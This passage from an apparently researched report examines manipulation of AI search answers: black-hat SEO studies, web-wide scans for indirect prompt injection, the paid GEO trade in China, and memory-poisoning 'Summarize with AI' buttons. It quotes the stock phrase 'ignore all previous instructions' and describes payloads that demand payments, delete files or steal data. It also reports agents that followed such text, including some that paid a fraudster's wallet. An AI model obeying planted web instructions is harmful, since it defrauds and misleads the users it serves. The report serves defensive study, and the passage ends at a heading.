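In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), Netcraft, a company that tracks online fraud, cites findings that AI search engines filter out 99.78% of traditional search spam and that methods built for AI retrieval double the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers. Both figures come from another Fudan study, *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), but from separate experiments with different measures.

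For the first experiment, the researchers collected 1,000 spam sites that had appeared in Google's top 50 results, each paired with the search that found it. The sites used five old techniques, such as cloaking, where a site shows search engines a different page from the one visitors see. They ran each search three times on nine AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity but not Google's AI Overviews. They counted an attack as blocked if the spam site was missing from the answer's references.

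The second column below gives the average share of attacks blocked at each stage, among those that reached it. The third applies those averages to 1,000 attacks.

| Stage | Share blocked | Out of 1,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting the question | 15.7% | 157 |
| Searching and ranking | 98.2% | 828 |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | 13 |
| Not blocked | | 2 |

The paper does report the 99.78% figure, and most of the blocking did happen during retrieval. But "filter" suggests that the engines recognised the spam, which often wasn't necessary. ChatGPT blocked 75.8% of the attacks at the first stage by not searching. In about seven in ten of those cases, it treated the query as a statement instead of a request to search.

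Rewriting the query also disrupted spam that depended on exact wording. When Chen and colleagues entered the engines' rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% no longer returned the spam site.

The team's choice of sites also favours the AI engines, because every site had already succeeded on Google. Another search system could look resistant simply by ranking pages differently. The average also leaves out differences between engines. Multiplying the stage results for each engine gives about 16 successful attacks per 1,000 on Komo, a small commercial engine, six on Perplexity and none on ChatGPT. These results come from older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

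### What doubled, and compared with what

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 websites on a domain they controlled, each promoting a different invented brand of the same type of product. Of the nine groups of 50 sites, seven each used a new technique aimed at AI search, one used an old spam technique, and one had no optimisation. The researchers told each engine to search only their domain and recommend a product from it, and repeated the request ten times.

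Rewritten-query stuffing and segmented text did best overall. The first fills a page with the searches an AI engine is likely to generate from a user's question, and the second breaks the page into shorter paragraphs. The table shows each group's share of the test sites that appeared in an engine's final references. If technique made no difference, each group would get about 11%.

| Engine | No optimisation | Rewritten-query stuffing | Segmented text |
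| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Komo | 2.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Storm | 14.0% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 0% | 51.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% |
| Open WebUI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues measured the "doubling" against both unoptimised pages and the old spam technique. The old spam never made up more than 1.2% of an engine's final references, so the unoptimised pages in the table are the harder comparison. Against them, the gain was much larger than double on some engines, but on others the technique did nothing or backfired. Some of the counts behind these results are probably tiny. Perplexity's shares are all multiples of 12.5%, which would fit a total of only eight appearances. Open WebUI retrieved test pages but included none in its final references. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused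 to open any of the pages, so the doubling doesn't apply to either product.

Netcraft concludes that the retrieval stage catches generic spam but not content engineered for AI search. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) interpret the study similarly in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. The second experiment cannot support that contrast, because the engines searched only the researchers' domain, so the test pages never had to outrank the rest of the web. Nestaas and colleagues' camera test had the same limitation.

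Liu and colleagues' articles did have to compete with the rest of the web, so they are better evidence of whether content written for AI search gets through retrieval. The engines cited them in 17.5% of all answers during the first week, and nearly three quarters of those answers were about the protocol the researchers had invented.

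## Scans of the web for hidden instructions

Live tests show that planted text can reach AI answers. Researchers search stored copies of web pages for wording aimed at AI systems, such as "if you are an AI", to find out whether people already plant such text. A match is at most evidence of an attempt, because the writer may have been joking and a stored page doesn't show which AI systems read it. The method finds only indirect prompt injection, because planted claims have no distinctive wording to search for.

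### Job seekers and protesters, 2024

In August 2024, the security company Kaspersky published an early survey, *What is prompt injection?*, on its research site, Securelist. The researchers looked for well-known phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" in three search engines and in Kaspersky's own collections of scam pages and emails. They found just under 1,000 pages with the wording and sorted the ones they judged to be injections into four groups.

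Job seekers hid praise for themselves in their online CVs, using tiny text or text the same colour as the background. Some businesses did the same for their products, and the homepage of a popular data-processing tool had an instruction for chatbots to recommend the tool "passionately". Protesters against AI put instructions on their personal pages, usually in plain view, and Kaspersky assumed that most of them were writing for human visitors. The last group used the phrase, which had become a meme by that summer, to expose or insult suspected bots on social media.

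Kaspersky found no malicious injections in the scam pages or spam emails it examined. This is useful evidence because criminals' early attempts would probably have turned up there. But Kaspersky didn't check images or disguised text, and it couldn't measure how common injections were because nobody knows how many pages a search engine checks for a phrase.

### 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues could estimate a rate because they used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from its October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is one site's address, such as www.example.com).

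That is about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. An AI agent that read 1,000 of these pages at random would have less than a 1% chance of encountering an injection. Real agents tend to read pages that rank well in search, where the risk from this kind of text may be even lower. The injection rate was low among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply outside the top 100,000, but some popular sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services also had raised rates.

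The larger total of 15,387 injections includes results from Censys and Shodan, the two indexes of internet-connected servers. Khodayari and colleagues used these indexes to collect more examples, and the results don't help estimate a rate. The two indexes supplied 22% of the injections but 86% of the 2,042 hosts. Half of all the hosts sent an instruction in a header called X-LLM. A header is a technical line that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.

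The 15,387 injections use only 363 templates, and one template accounts for 3,504 of them. About 78% of the injections appeared in a site's own content, 20% in content that a platform hosted for someone else, and 1.4% in user interactions. So site owners probably added most of these instructions themselves, and few look like text that a stranger added to someone else's page.

### What the instructions are for

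Two researchers on the team grouped similar instructions and labelled their purposes. One instruction could have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
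| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot detection as defensive. This division seems too neat, since the host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts contain both disruptive and protective instructions. In one example, a writer trying to keep AI companies away tells AI systems to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Nearly all the disruptive instructions ask for corrupted output such as nonsense or endless repetition, while 157 contain commands for actions such as deleting files or databases.

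Reputation manipulation is the category closest to poisoning for gain. It covers 1,257 pages, which would be only about one page per million even if all of them came from Common Crawl. The number of hosts better indicates how many people do this, because a site owner can put the same line on every page. Two hosts produced all 542 demands to be cited as a source, more than a third of the category. The 502 demands for a positive review came from 85 hosts. Only 48 instructions promoted a job candidate.

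The 13 attempts to obtain data look mostly amateurish. One is a request that any AI reading the page email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

### How long the text stays up

The team looked up older copies of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated snapshots of websites.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Share of copies already containing an injection |
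| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections are highly durable. But they started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they missed every page whose owner had already removed the injection. The table gives the ages of only the injections that survived, and a typical new one may last a much shorter time.

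Another check by the team also suggests this. In January 2026, about three months after the snapshot, they reloaded the pages that held injections in ordinary page elements to see whether a visitor could read the text. They no longer found 1,583 of the 4,608 injections (34%). Some owners had taken down a listing or changed a form, and some sites may have shown the team's automated browser a different page. The check left out injections in headers, which may last longer because site owners rarely edit headers.

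The archive copies show that at least 5,672 pages contained instructions to AI systems by about October 2024, 20 months after Greshake and colleagues named the attack. Given the purposes above, few of those pages were likely meant to poison AI retrieval for gain.

### Google's scan, April 2026

Google researchers searched several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each of 2–3 billion pages, for common injection phrases. Most matches were false positives from research papers, teaching material and security articles that discussed the attack. The researchers then used Gemini to classify each passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

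The remaining instructions were mostly pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, promotion, and harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. One site lured AI agents to a page that streams text forever. One promotional instruction was so elaborate that it seemed to come from automated search-optimisation software. If such software becomes common, a business could add injections to its site without knowing how they work.

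Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete files. It calls these malicious, and this category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The category also excludes promotion, the more obvious way to make money from an injection, so the figure doesn't measure growth in poisoning for gain.

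Most of the writers seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Google did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

### Cases from security companies

Unit 42 published its report in March 2026, using Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring data. The report gives percentages but no sample size. The most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

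Unit 42's most elaborate case is the scam advertisement it first reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI reviewer that a compliance team had already approved the ad. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, some in invisible text, some in code or in several languages, and some that a script assembled after a delay. The seller had clearly put work into the page and stood to make money from it, but Unit 42 knew of no such attack that had succeeded.

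Of the 12 other cases Unit 42 lists, four are demands for a payment or purchase, including one for $5,000 through PayPal. Three are promotions for a fake betting site, a spa and a job candidate. Four are attempts to produce nonsense or damage a system, and one is a request for a company's contact data.

Forcepoint, another security vendor, published ten examples in April (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). Its monitoring looked for four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM". Two of the ten examples seek money, and one of those is the $5,000 PayPal page that Unit 42 had already listed, so the two reports are not fully independent. Others instruct an AI to refuse to discuss a page and write a poem about corn, or to credit a blogger and keep mentioning cows.

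The newest scan, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), searched only the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. Of the 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI systems, most just pointed to another resource, such as a file written for AI agents. Thirty sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. In a follow-up, the same company read 113,457 files written for AI agents and found injection attempts in two.

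| Scan | Where researchers looked | Amount searched | What they reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securelist, 2024 | Search engines, scam pages, emails | Unknown | Just under 1,000 pages with the wording |
| Unit 42, March 2026 | Company monitoring data | Not published | The ad-review case and 12 others |
| Google, April 2026 | Common Crawl | 2–3 billion pages a month | Malicious cases up 32%, no counts |
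| Sewani, April 2026 | Company monitoring data | Not published | 10 examples |
| Khodayari and colleagues, 2026 | Common Crawl, Censys, Shodan | 1.2 billion addresses, plus the two indexes | 15,387 injections |
| Andrews, October 2026 | Common Crawl headers | 217 million responses | 30 sites |

### Whether models obey

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions from their collection, each with one page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every response to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of the request for a summary.

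Models complied in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML, the code behind a web page. The HTML rate was lower partly because some models couldn't handle the longer HTML pages, and 20.3% of the HTML trials ended in an error. Without those trials, the HTML rate rises to about 1.4%, so the format still made a difference, which developers can use as a defence.

The closed models complied in 0.6% of trials across all formats, compared with 4.2% for the smallest open ones. The closed-model figure is based on only five successful injections in 800 trials of two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. In six trials, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

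These rates apply to instructions people had put on websites, many of them jokes. Guo and Wei's commands, written for an experiment, succeeded 24.9% of the time without added defences. Their models and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models that resist most of the instructions now on the web could still follow better-written ones. The sample included each different instruction once, however common it was, so 3.9% is not the chance that a randomly chosen injection works.

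The trials also tested models alone rather than whole agents. The researchers gave each page directly to the model, so it didn't have to be retrieved first. The model had no email account or payment card to misuse, and no developer had given it rules for using such tools. A model that adds a silly phrase to a summary might still refuse to send money. On the other hand, an agent that reads dozens of pages in one task has more chances to go wrong. Khodayari and colleagues say real agents could be more or less susceptible.

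*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two criminal campaigns that the security company Zscaler had found by July 2026. One used a fake documentation page for a Python library. Hidden instructions on the page told AI coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative.

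Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the fake with the real site. These results count models, so they can't be compared directly with the 3.9% figure, which counts trials. The test shows that a real criminal page can make some agents pay, at least in a sandbox.

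The user's permission can matter as much as the choice of model. Andrews showed test headers to three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By default the models did not act on the headers, but they obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

### "Actively weaponized" and "limited sophistication"

Google and Forcepoint published their findings in the same week, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted. Forcepoint's Sewani concluded that indirect prompt injection is "actively weaponized across the open web", almost the same words Unit 42 had used the month before. Google saw "limited sophistication". Both descriptions can fit similar data, because the security companies were mainly describing what the instructions would do if they worked, while Google was judging how sophisticated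 they were.

Unit 42 says it rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker intends, because it has little information about which ones succeed. A line telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", however unlikely it is to work. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to succeed.

The danger of a command also depends on what AI systems can do, so a crude command can become more dangerous without its author learning anything new. In 2024 Securelist treated a command to delete all files as a joke, since it seemed naive to imagine a model with both internet access and full control of a computer. Sewani takes a similar command seriously because coding agents can now run commands on a developer's machine.

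Much of the disagreement is about intent, and the security companies tend to assume the more sinister one. Sewani classes one page as an attempt to steal secret keys, although the page also includes an instruction to AI systems not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden answer to a puzzle, so the page may well be a training exercise. The example Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated imitates one of Anthropic's internal control strings, in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is there to disguise an attack, but the comment may be a joke, as labelled. Andrews found similar strings on two sites, in headers with names such as "X-AI-Makes-Us-Dumber", and interpreted them as pushback against AI agents.

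Sewani also takes shared wording across several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of injections, but their data did not show coordination. People who copy a meme or a ready-made header from one another would also produce this repetition.

Commercial interests may affect the wording too. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against these attacks, and both end their reports by recommending their own products. Google sells AI systems that read web pages, so it has a reason to reassure users.

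Most of the instructions that researchers have found fit the description "limited sophistication", but a few fit "actively weaponized", mainly the ad-review page and the two campaigns that Zscaler reported. Those campaigns are newer than Google's data. Their operators used search-optimisation tricks to push their pages up the results so that an agent would be more likely to find them, which most laboratory attackers never had to do.

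### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media. It also excludes the emails, support tickets and CVs that people send directly to organisations. These gaps probably explain why Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 instructions promoting job candidates, although recruitment was the one area where Kaspersky had seen active use two years earlier. Google has said it will study social media separately.

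A site can also use cloaking to hide an injection from an archive's crawler and show it only to AI agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had identified the visitor as an AI bot. Those sites have the information they would need to serve different text to bots, but the headers aren't evidence that they do.

Searching for known phrases leaves the most serious gap. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model to drop its current task, and they suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. But many of the best-known injection phrases are orders to ignore earlier instructions, so a search built on known phrases will mostly find injections of that kind. It would miss an instruction in unfamiliar words, another language or an image. It would also miss text that gives no command, such as the friendly greeting and product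 praise that sometimes worked for Nestaas and colleagues.

The counts are therefore minimums. A careful attacker has good reason to avoid phrases that security companies search for, so these scans would tend to find mostly crude attempts even if more sophisticated attacks were spreading.

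## Companies promoting themselves through AI answers

Hidden commands on web pages are a small part of what businesses do to influence AI answers. A company can also write a request for the assistant into a link, pay an agency to publish praise, or publish its own list of the best products and rank itself first. Most companies do this under their own names, so they are easier to study than criminals.

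### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies were adding a second request, to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later when the user asks about something else.

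Because the user clicks the link, the assistant receives the whole request as if the user had typed it. Microsoft's defences include separating the user's instructions from outside content, but that may not help much when the outsider's words arrive as the user's instructions.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found at least 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive requests, companies told the assistant to remember whole passages of marketing copy. Some of the sites also had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust strangers' comments on it.

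Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins and a ready-made software package called CiteMET. CiteMET began as a marketing idea for responding to falling search traffic. Yesilyurt published it in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (2025) on 29 June, the day the idea came up. Three days later, Yesilyurt's *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025) reported hundreds of responses and said that teams had already started testing. Microsoft's report came more than seven months after the first post.

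Microsoft has good evidence of attempts but did not measure their effect. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether a saved note changed any recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is invented, though it did demonstrate an assistant saving a fictional website as a trusted source. It also wrote that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

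### The paid trade in China

Companies can also hire GEO services to promote them in AI answers. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television devoted part of its annual consumer-rights gala to these services. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international channel, reported the next day that companies could pay such services to make almost any product prominent in AI answers.

The fake wristband described earlier came from this broadcast. The insider who invented it used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program bought openly on a Chinese shopping site, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). One provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. Its founder told the broadcaster that every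 business loved the service and hoped its competitors wouldn't use it.

The broadcaster staged the test, and a seller's guarantee is advertising. China Media Project also argues that the coverage was part of a coordinated official campaign, in which senior figures linked "AI poisoning" to hostile foreign forces. That is a reason to be careful with the more dramatic claims, but the prices and the open sale of the software don't depend on them.

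Listed companies now meet GEO vendors and public-relations firms before they announce earnings, a GEO executive told Caixin Global. The vendors record how AI systems currently answer investors' likely questions, write material that supports the company's version, and publish it where the systems tend to retrieve information. They charge about 50,000 yuan ($7,300) a quarter and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the preferred version. They also offer to plant damaging information about competitors. This account comes from someone in the trade, so it is better evidence of what vendors offer than of whether their services work.

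Nobody seems to know how big the trade is. The research firm iiMedia put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025 and forecast $13.6 billion for 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. Caixin Global reported that Global Info Research expects the GEO market to reach only $7.3 billion by 2031. The two firms must be counting different things, and neither separates honest work from deception.

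Two fines provide firmer evidence that vendors publish false claims. In May 2026, inspectors visited Beijing Baifu Technology, a GEO firm (Yang, 2026, *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*). On the office wall they found six award plaques from bodies with no legal registration, which the firm had bought for 2,400 yuan. Its website claimed a rating of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. The firm had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising and used media agencies to spread them, to improve its position in AI answers. It also used an invented AI search result to illustrate its success. The firm accepted the penalty of 50,000 yuan and said no client had suffered.

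In October, a regulator in Shenzhen fined another GEO firm the same amount, as ITHome reported in *给AI植入广告涉"虚假宣传"，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The firm had a system for testing which content AI models are more likely to use, and it posted made-up industry ratings on several social platforms to get AI systems to cite them. Neither case shows how many users saw the false ratings. The fines are small, equal to one quarter's fee for the earnings service that Caixin Global described.

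### Companies that rank themselves first

Many software companies use a simpler method, the self-promotional listicle. The publisher writes an article such as "The ten best help-desk programs" and ranks its own product first. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Lily Ray, who ran the fake Google update test, identified 184 of these lists from 146 brands, with rapid growth in 2025.

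Ray then collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best software of a given type, on three dates between April and June 2026. The answers cited 323 self-promotional lists. In 224 cases (69%), Google cited the list but did not recommend the company that wrote it, and it often recommended that company's competitors. For "best help desk software", Google cited a list in which the firm Pylon ranks itself first, then recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which also appear on Pylon's list.

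Ray believes Google has changed how it treats these lists. The 69% figure can't establish that, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with, and Google would probably have recommended Zendesk anyway. But the figure does show that a citation is a poor measure of success. The companies Google recommended tended to be well known, with many other sites mentioning and linking to them.

A small company can try to manufacture that kind of support. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, Ray describes companies in the same industry that agree to include each other in their lists.

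In the same article, Ray suggested that Google had begun to penalise these lists in ordinary search. Search Engine Land reported that several companies had lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility within weeks, although Google had not confirmed any change. *Self-Promotional Listicles*, by the marketing agency Grow and Convert, disputes Ray's explanation. It says the lists made up less than 10% of the posts on each blog for which the agency had figures, so something else, such as poor AI-written articles, may have caused the decline. It also shows six of the agency's client lists that kept their positions. However, the agency profits from writing such lists. It also says it never ranks a client as the best, so its six examples don't show how Google treats the kind of list Ray criticised.

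### Requests hidden in papers and CVs

Individuals use hidden text too, usually to influence a single decision about a paper or a job application.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. Some of the instructions asked for only positive comments. One author defended the text as a way to catch reviewers who were using AI against the rules. A request for praise is an odd way to do that, though, because the author benefits if nobody notices it.

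Hidden text seems to be much more common in job applications than in the web scans. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Some of that text may be lists of keywords instead of commands, so the number of injections could be much lower. These counts of attempts don't show how many authors got a better review or an interview.

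### Whether rewriting pays once everyone does it

Businesses might eventually lose interest in optimisation if it rarely worked, or stopped working when competitors copied it. Puerto and colleagues tested whether either is true with C-SEO Bench, which contains more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. They gave a model several documents per question, rewrote one of them, and measured how many places earlier the model cited it. For comparison, they moved an unchanged document to the top of the model's input, as a high search ranking might do.

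The best of the rewriting methods in most subjects was to add a short summary for AI systems at the start of the document. These are the average places gained with GPT-4o-mini:

| Subject | Added summary | Moved to first position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail products | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Debates | 0.15 | 1.54 |

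Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and all three were for retail products or video games. With a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewriting method produced a significant gain. Results for individual products were also fairly unpredictable. In retail, the summary improved a product's place in 26.2% of cases, worsened it in 12.8%, and made no difference in the rest.

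Puerto and colleagues then applied the same method to more of the competing documents. The average gain was largest when they applied it to one document in ten, and it fell towards zero as they applied it to the rest. This is unavoidable when gains are measured by rank, since one document can move up only if another moves down.

The results suggest that a business would gain more from improving its search ranking than from rewording its pages for AI. But both models are now old, and Puerto and colleagues tested only honest rewriting, so a false rating or a hidden command might have a larger effect.

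### Two firms that can't stop

Companies may keep manipulating AI answers even as the gains fall, because a company that stops alone may do worse than one that continues. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) analyses this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

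Two firms sell the same product, and in each period each decides whether to attack, which means manipulating the AI's ranking. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A firm that succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse, users trust them less, and the market shrinks to a fraction *β* of its former value. With the full market worth 1, a firm receives:

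- if neither attacks: 1/2
- if it attacks alone: *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 − *c*
- if only its rival attacks: (1 − *p*)/2
- if both attack: *βp*²/2 + *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 − *c*

Suppose the market is worth $1 million a year, an attack costs $50,000 a year and works half the time, and the market shrinks to 40% of its value when both attacks succeed. These numbers are invented.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B attacks |
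| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A holds back** | A: $500,000; B: $500,000 | A: $250,000; B: $700,000 |
| **Firm A attacks** | A: $700,000; B: $250,000 | A: $375,000; B: $375,000 |

A earns $200,000 more by attacking if B holds back, and $125,000 more if B attacks too. So in a single year both firms attack, and each ends up $125,000 worse off than if neither had. The founder of the Chinese GEO service described his customers similarly.

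Repetition gives the firms a reason to hold back. Suppose each firm refrains until the other attacks, and from then on attacks every year. A firm that breaks the truce gains $200,000 once, then loses $125,000 in every later year. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the firm values future income. Hu shows that restraint pays if the present value of a dollar received next year is at least:

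(*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²)

In the example this comes to 62 cents. Most established firms value next year's income at more than that, so they should hold back. This conclusion changes when attacks become cheap. The table below keeps the same market but adds an annual cost of $2,000, about the price of the cheapest Chinese subscription.

| Cost of attack | Success rate | Restraint pays if next year's dollar is worth at least |
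| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | 50% | 62 cents |
| $50,000 | 25% | 52 cents |
| $2,000 | 50% | 76 cents |
| $2,000 | 25% | 86 cents |

A defence that halves the success rate of attacks makes it easier for two firms to refrain from attacking each other if attacks are expensive, but harder if they are cheap. Restraint becomes harder because attacks that rarely work do little damage even when both firms use them, so neither firm has much to fear from retaliation. Hu therefore recommends raising the cost of attacking and penalising attempts whether or not they succeed.

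Restraint is probably less stable in real markets than in Hu's model. Hu assumes that each firm can see whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that a real company sees only rankings, citations and traffic. The worked example has only two firms, whereas a software maker with 50 competitors cannot retaliate against one without hurting the others. Hu also assumes how much widespread manipulation would affect users' trust. If it damaged the market less than assumed, restraint would be even harder to sustain.

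### Where honest optimisation ends

Marketers argue that a company may recommend its own product if it is open about doing so. Grow and Convert puts its clients' products first in an article because readers pay less attention further down, but it doesn't claim to have tested the alternatives or declare a winner. It says people comparing software expect a sales pitch on a company's website. This is a reasonable defence of the page itself, but it is weaker once an answer engine repeats the pitch, because the user may not realise who wrote it.

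The "Summarize with AI" buttons are harder to defend. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) compared them to search optimisation. A reader objected that they were closer to a known web attack in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a command to another. The reader's comparison is better because the buttons try to change the user's own saved notes, whereas ordinary optimisation changes what a company publishes.

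Search companies already have rules on some of this. Bing banned prompt injection on web pages in July 2024 and can demote or remove pages that use it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). In February 2026, Microsoft rewrote Bing's guidelines to accept GEO by name and expand the rules against abusing it, Search Engine Journal reported. On 15 May, Google stated that its spam policies cover AI answers in Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) noted that this added no new rules. The same month, Google (2026) announced its guide for website owners.

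| Practice | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Stating facts directly, with the main points near the top | Bing recommends it |
| Splitting pages into small pieces for AI | Google says it is unnecessary |
| Arranging fake mentions on other sites | Google says it is less useful than it seems |
| Making a page for every version of a question, mainly to influence AI answers | Google treats it as spam |
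| Hiding text from human readers to manipulate search | Google treats it as spam |
| Engineering text to trigger AI citations | Bing treats it as abuse |
| Commands to the language model | Bing treats them as abuse |

Much of this depends on purpose, which a search engine can't observe. Short factual statements at the top of a page follow Bing's advice, but the same format would suit a planted claim. Google's definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate AI responses "in Google Search", so it is unclear whether its policy covers a button that opens another company's assistant.

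China has begun to write rules for the whole trade. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes voluntary standards for how vendors measure visibility, write contracts, set prices and avoid manipulation. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, write in the business news outlet Yicai that existing Chinese law covers the clearest cases. They consider it legitimate for a company to publish true, checkable information, even repeatedly, in the hope that AI will recommend the company. They consider inventing a ranking or an expert review false advertising. The hard cases fall between these, such as a campaign of individually true statements that together mislead.

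Chen and Zhu also argue that a regulator can punish an invented rating without proving that any AI system repeated it or that any customer believed it. To show that a company had disrupted an AI service, the regulator would need much more evidence, including repeated tests over time, because a single answer may be due to chance. Regulators can therefore act on attempts alone, which is useful when few people outside the AI companies can measure how far an invented rating has spread.

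## Fraud and malware reaching AI answers

Fraudsters were planting fake customer-support numbers in search results long before answer engines existed. Graphika, a company that tracks coordinated activity online, has followed one such number through nearly identical scams since November 2016. When a number like that turns up in an AI answer, its owner may have been targeting the AI system, or the answer engine may have fetched old search spam. Most of the evidence comes from security companies. It shows fairly clearly that criminal material reaches AI answers, but it is much weaker on what the criminals were targeting or how much money people lost.

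### Search spam in Google's new feature, March 2024

In March 2024, Google began adding AI summaries to some ordinary search results, a feature then called Search Generative Experience. Lily Ray, who later studied self-promotional lists, noticed that the summaries were recommending spam sites. HKCERT reported that the news site BleepingComputer followed the links and found fake iPhone giveaways, tech-support scams and unwanted Chrome extensions. According to SC Media, many of the sites shared page templates and the same type of web address, which suggested a single search-spam campaign.

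This is early evidence that spam sites can reach AI answers, but the spammers probably weren't targeting AI, because the feature had only just appeared in ordinary results and they had had little time to design pages for it. BGR reported that Google quickly removed some of the results and said its existing spam defences also protected the AI feature. The spam sites had presumably got past those defences.

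### A fake airline number, step by step

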